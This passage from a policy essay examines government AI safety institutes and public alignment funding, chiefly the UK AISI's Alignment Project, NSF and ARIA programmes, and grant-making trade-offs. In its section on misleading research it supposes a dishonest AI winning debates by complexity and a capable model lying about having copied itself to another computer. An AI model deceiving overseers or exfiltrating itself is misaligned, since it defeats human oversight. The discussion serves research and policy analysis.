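Defenders of the institutes reply that nobody else in government can check what a developer says about its model. The National Security Agency is a partial exception because it can judge a model's hacking skills, but its findings are secret and hacking is only one of the dangers. Private evaluators can do some of the checking, though companies can limit their access or stop inviting them. The June ban supports the defenders' argument. The government acted after a warning from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and sells its own AI models. Without government testers, the administration would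 have had to rely on either Amazon's claims or Anthropic's.

How much false assurance an institute gives depends partly on what it reports. A finding such as "We got past this safeguard in six hours" remains true and useful even if the testers missed something worse, whereas no current test can support the claim that a model is safe. UK AISI's best work has reported specific vulnerabilities, which are hard for a company to present as proof that its model is safe.

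CAISI's current position makes false assurance more likely. A company can truthfully say that the US government tested its model, but the government does not publish the results, so the public cannot tell whether the model did well. Publishing even a short list of failures would reduce this problem and cost far less than the $100 million that Obernolte wants.

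## Public money for alignment research

No government test can yet show that a frontier model is safe, so UK AISI also pays outside researchers to work on alignment. This funding challenges those who prioritize alignment and doubt the value of policy, because officials used their jobs to get technical research done.

### Where the Alignment Project came from

In May 2025 UK AISI's alignment team explained its strategy. The team would sketch a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) for a proposed alignment method to find the steps that nobody could yet justify. Many of these gaps look like ordinary problems in theoretical computer science or other existing fields, so UK AISI would find specialists who weren't working on alignment and pay them to start. The team thought the known problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as alignment research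 had.

It isn't clear who first proposed turning this strategy into an international fund. The people who ran the fund came from research and policy. Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, had led research teams at DeepMind. Benjamin Hilton, the head of alignment, had worked for 80,000 Hours, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. Alex Holness-Tofts, who led strategy and operations, had built a headhunting service for 80,000 Hours, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme.

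The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its backers included the British and Canadian governments, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) reports that Canada offered up to $1 million for Canadian research and Amazon up to £5 million in computing credits. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total had grown to £27 million by February 2026, after OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government joined. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, so the fund is only partly public.

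Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, called alignment research "a global public good", according to City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic*. If a researcher in Toronto finds a way to stop models from deceiving their developers, Britain benefits as much as Canada, so each government has a reason to let the other pay. A shared fund is one way to address this problem. The British government also had a commercial motive. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quotes the government's claim that solving alignment "removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption".

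### From 800 applications to 60 grants

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out how the institute chose proposals. Applicants first wrote up to 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve, with a short plan and budget. UK AISI judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and of practical use, and whether the team could deliver it. It then gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to improve their proposals with an expert it assigned to them. A panel that excluded those experts made the final assessment.

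Each coalition member could also score proposals by its own criteria. OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI probably had little to do with the first round, since it announced its contribution only a day before UK AISI announced the grants. Anthropic and Amazon, however, had been members from the start.

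UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average of about £450,000 each.

- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information affect an AI system's behaviour. One of their subjects is memory. An employer can't make a person forget yesterday's conversation, but a developer can do this to an AI, which may offer new ways to control it.
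- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it has less reason to deceive anyone.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results may be easier to predict.

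By early December 2026, UK AISI had apparently published no assessment of the 60 projects' findings. That is unsurprising after ten months, since grant holders write their final reports when their projects end.

More disappointingly, the fund seems to have stopped after one round. In February UK AISI said applications for a second would open in the summer, and in March its *Our priority research areas* still gave that date. But by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. In the meantime, Irving, Holness-Tofts and another member of the alignment team had co-founded Resolution, the research organisation that plans to automate much of its theoretical work. Losing the people who ran the first round may partly explain the delay.

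### Self-driving cars and mathematical proofs

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at American universities, started a programme for safe AI two years before Britain did. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) called for proposals in February 2023. Open Philanthropy gave the programme $5 million for research grants. Cooper (2024) reported in June 2024 that 11 projects would receive $10.9 million. If all of Open Philanthropy's money went to these projects, a private foundation provided nearly half of their funding.

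Few of the 11 projects that NSF describes are about alignment in Christiano's sense, where the worry is that an AI pursues the wrong goal. Researchers in Virginia test self-driving software with rare but realistic situations. A car can be dangerous without pursuing the wrong goal, for example if it fails to see a pedestrian in fog. Another team works on power grids, and a Princeton group monitors robots and intervenes when they act unsafely. Only two of the projects focus on systems that, like ChatGPT, generate text or other content.

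A project at Wisconsin-Madison is closer to alignment research than it first appears. It develops ways to detect data unlike anything the system was trained on, and goal misgeneralisation also shows up in unfamiliar situations. Such a detector could show an operator when to be suspicious of an AI system, but not what the system was trying to do.

NSF has since archived the programme, but a successor may be on the way. Granted AI, a company that sells universities help with grant applications, described plans by NSF and the Pentagon's research agency for university grants of about $750,000 to $3 million, launching in summer 2026. The company has a commercial reason to make these plans sound firm.

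Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has a larger and more specialised programme called Safeguarded AI, with £59 million in funding. The teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include specialists in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. For example, engineers might prove that an AI system running a power grid never overloads a line, but the system could still meet that specification by cutting off power to a hospital.

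UK AISI's alignment team suspects that full formal verification is too hard, and thinks experiments on current models may be too weak as evidence about future ones. It therefore looks for proofs that a training method will produce the right behaviour given enough data, time and computing power. AISI and ARIA, both British public bodies, are thus backing different approaches, which is sensible when nobody knows which will work. ARIA also belongs to the Alignment Project's coalition. There is apparently no public evidence yet that a developer has adopted a method from any of the three programmes.

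### Public, philanthropic and company money

The known sums cover different periods, so the comparison is rough.

| Source of the money | Amount | Announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSF, with Open Philanthropy | $10.9 million | June 2024 |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million ($79 million) | 2024 |
| The Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | July 2025 and February 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy's grants for technical alignment and oversight | About $12 million | During 2024 |
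| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | Up to $160 million | July 2026 |

The Alignment Project opened with £15 million (about $20 million), which Transformer estimated was more than Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment in the previous year. A year later the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, promised Resolution $160 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's full budget. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Alexander Berger, the foundation's head, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as quoted in Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

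Spending by AI companies is much harder to count. A company might have 100 people on its alignment team and another 400 who train its models to follow instructions, build classifiers and look for misuse. If each person costs $1 million a year including computing power, the company could claim to spend either $100 million or $500 million on safety. Customers want a chatbot that follows instructions, so the company would do much of the second group's work even if nobody feared misaligned AI. Computing costs are also hard to divide, because one test can measure both how capable and how honest a model is.

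A total would also not show what kind of research the money pays for. Irving argues in *Reflections on AISI* that safety work inside AI companies covers a "fairly narrow space" of strategies. He thinks companies do the research that needs their computing power and unreleased models, and then come to see it as the research that matters. He was about to start an independent organisation when he wrote this, so he had an interest in making the argument. But OpenAI gave a similar reason for contributing to the fund, saying that outside teams can pursue ideas that don't fit a company's plans. If they are right, £27 million for neglected ideas could achieve more than the same amount added to a company's existing programme.

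### Research that only looks useful

A minister can decide to spend £27 million on alignment without being able to tell whether a proposal would help. Experts disagree about which proposals would help, but they know some of the ways a promising result can be misleading.

Debate, a method that UK AISI's team has studied closely, is a good example. Two AI systems argue about a question, a person judges the argument, and training rewards the winner. Researchers hope that honesty is the best way to win. But a dishonest system can quickly produce a complicated argument whose flaw takes an honest opponent far longer to find. If each extra step in the argument doubled the work of finding the flaw, thirty extra steps would multiply that work by about a billion. Honesty might therefore win in an experiment with short arguments but lose when arguments are long. An official who didn't know of this problem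 might pay for another successful experiment with short arguments instead of asking applicants how their method deals with long ones.

Mathematical guarantees can mislead as well. A proof might show that a trained model will answer honestly 99.9% of the time. If the errors are random, a developer may be able to accept them. But a capable model that could choose when to err might answer 999 harmless questions honestly and then lie about whether it had copied itself to another computer.

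UK AISI's team suggests a more demanding experiment, in which one group secretly trains a model to have a bad goal. A second group then applies an alignment method without knowing what the first group did, and the researchers measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. A method that passed would have withstood a deliberate attempt to defeat it, though it could still fail on a more capable model.

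Judging research at this level takes people who could do it themselves. UK AISI had recruited more than 100 technical staff by August 2026, and they do more than assess grants. Within days of Irving's arrival, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. He had expected to give up technical safety research when he left DeepMind for government, but later called that expectation "a bad take" because he found so much worthwhile research to do outside the companies. His job combined technical research and policy, which Levin's 2022 advice had treated as separate careers.

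Relying on experts creates conflicts of interest because the field is small. Bengio advises the Alignment Project on its direction, and LawZero received one of its grants. He may have had no say in that decision, and his expertise is a good reason to want both his advice and his research. Still, UK AISI could make such grants easier to trust by publishing which advisers withdrew from which decisions.

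### Would someone else have paid?

Bergemann and Morris are known for their work in economics. Without the grant they would probably have worked on other economic problems, so the money seems to have brought new people to alignment, as the May 2025 strategy intended. The grant to LawZero may have sped up existing work or merely replaced money from another donor, since UK AISI was already citing Scientist AI as an existing research programme that May, before the fund opened.

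When a grant pays for work that another donor would have funded, the total amount of alignment research still grows if that donor spends the savings on a different alignment project. Suppose 40% of the £27 million went to work that somebody else would have funded, and half of the money those funders saved left the field. The grants would then have added £21.6 million to alignment research. Ohio State's *Event Recap* lists another funder of this kind of research, Schmidt Sciences, whose programme offered academics between $300,000 and $1 million for ways to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models.

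The grants probably didn't replace much spending by companies, because UK AISI deliberately chose areas it thought people in AI safety underrated. The companies might reply that they had considered some of these areas and found them unpromising. UK AISI could be right about some projects and the companies about others.

UK AISI could measure the effect of its grants better than it has by following the teams behind the 41 proposals it shortlisted but rejected. They are a natural comparison group, like applicants who narrowly miss a Horizon Fellowship. If 30 of the 41 teams did the same research without a grant, the program changed less than the £27 million figure suggests. The 800 applications are weaker evidence of unmet demand, because a mathematician studying how machines learn can describe almost the same project as alignment research or as ordinary theory, depending on the funder.

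A shortage of researchers can also limit what money achieves. Resolution lists the scarcity of experienced researchers among the obstacles to spending money on alignment, and admits that its own hiring may add to the shortage. It wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and does not plan to hire beginners who need a lot of supervision. In a field of this size, a large new grant may mostly raise salaries and move people between organisations. Grants to economists and mathematicians from other fields are less likely to have this effect.

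UK AISI has lost staff to the competition too. People who ran its alignment work went on to found an organisation with up to $160 million to spend. By Dafoe's field-building model, that is a success for the institute. But the British government also lost policy capacity, though Irving planned to remain an adviser.

### Seven months to award a grant

The Alignment Project announced its first grants almost seven months after it opened. NSF took 16 months from its call for proposals to the announcement that Cooper reported, though some of the researchers it funded may have received money earlier. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from its first conversation with Resolution to confirming the grant.

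How much this delay matters depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives three years after a programme opens, a seven-month wait uses up 19% of the available time and a 16-month wait 44%. If it takes ten years, the shares are 6% and 13%. Resolution also complains that research at "academic speed" can't keep up with companies that have more resources and learn from each experiment sooner. For someone who shares Christiano's fear of an AI takeover within three years, a project that reports in 2028 may have little value.

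Part of the delay was useful. Coefficient Giving could decide quickly because it was dealing with one group whose leaders had well-known records, but that approach is much less likely to find a pair of economists who have never worked on alignment. UK AISI had to compare applications from hundreds of institutions, and it spent a month helping the best applicants improve their plans. Other rules are harder to justify. For example, the fund normally pays its grant holders monthly in arrears, which is hard on a small non-profit with no savings.

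Slow research is also useful if today's methods of building AI reach their limits. OpenAI said it wanted to support work that would still matter in that case. A government can reasonably fund some projects that will help only if there is more time than Christiano expects, as long as it doesn't spend all its money on them.

### When a grant makes AI more capable

The Stanford project shows how hard it can be to separate alignment from general AI progress. Developers train a model with an optimiser, an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal connections. Many settings of those connections can score well, and nobody can reliably predict which one an optimiser will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli's method is meant to reach each setting with a known probability. If it works on large models, developers might be able to steer training away from the settings that produce misaligned behaviour.

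The researchers will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. This part could succeed even if the other part fails, which would give companies a cheaper way to train powerful models but no better way to align them. Something similar happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which came out of alignment research and made chatbots into a product.

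The added danger from one university project is probably small, because faster training is so valuable to AI companies that they have every reason to look for it themselves. They have less commercial reason to study which of many equally good settings an optimiser reaches, so the grant may contribute more to predictability than to speed. But none of the five criteria in UK AISI's guidance directly addresses whether a project could also make AI more capable. Resolution plans to publish its work openly after checking for this kind of dual use, and a public fund could make the same check before awarding a grant. UK AISI could have funded the Stanford project's steering experiments first, and its speed experiments only if steering worked.
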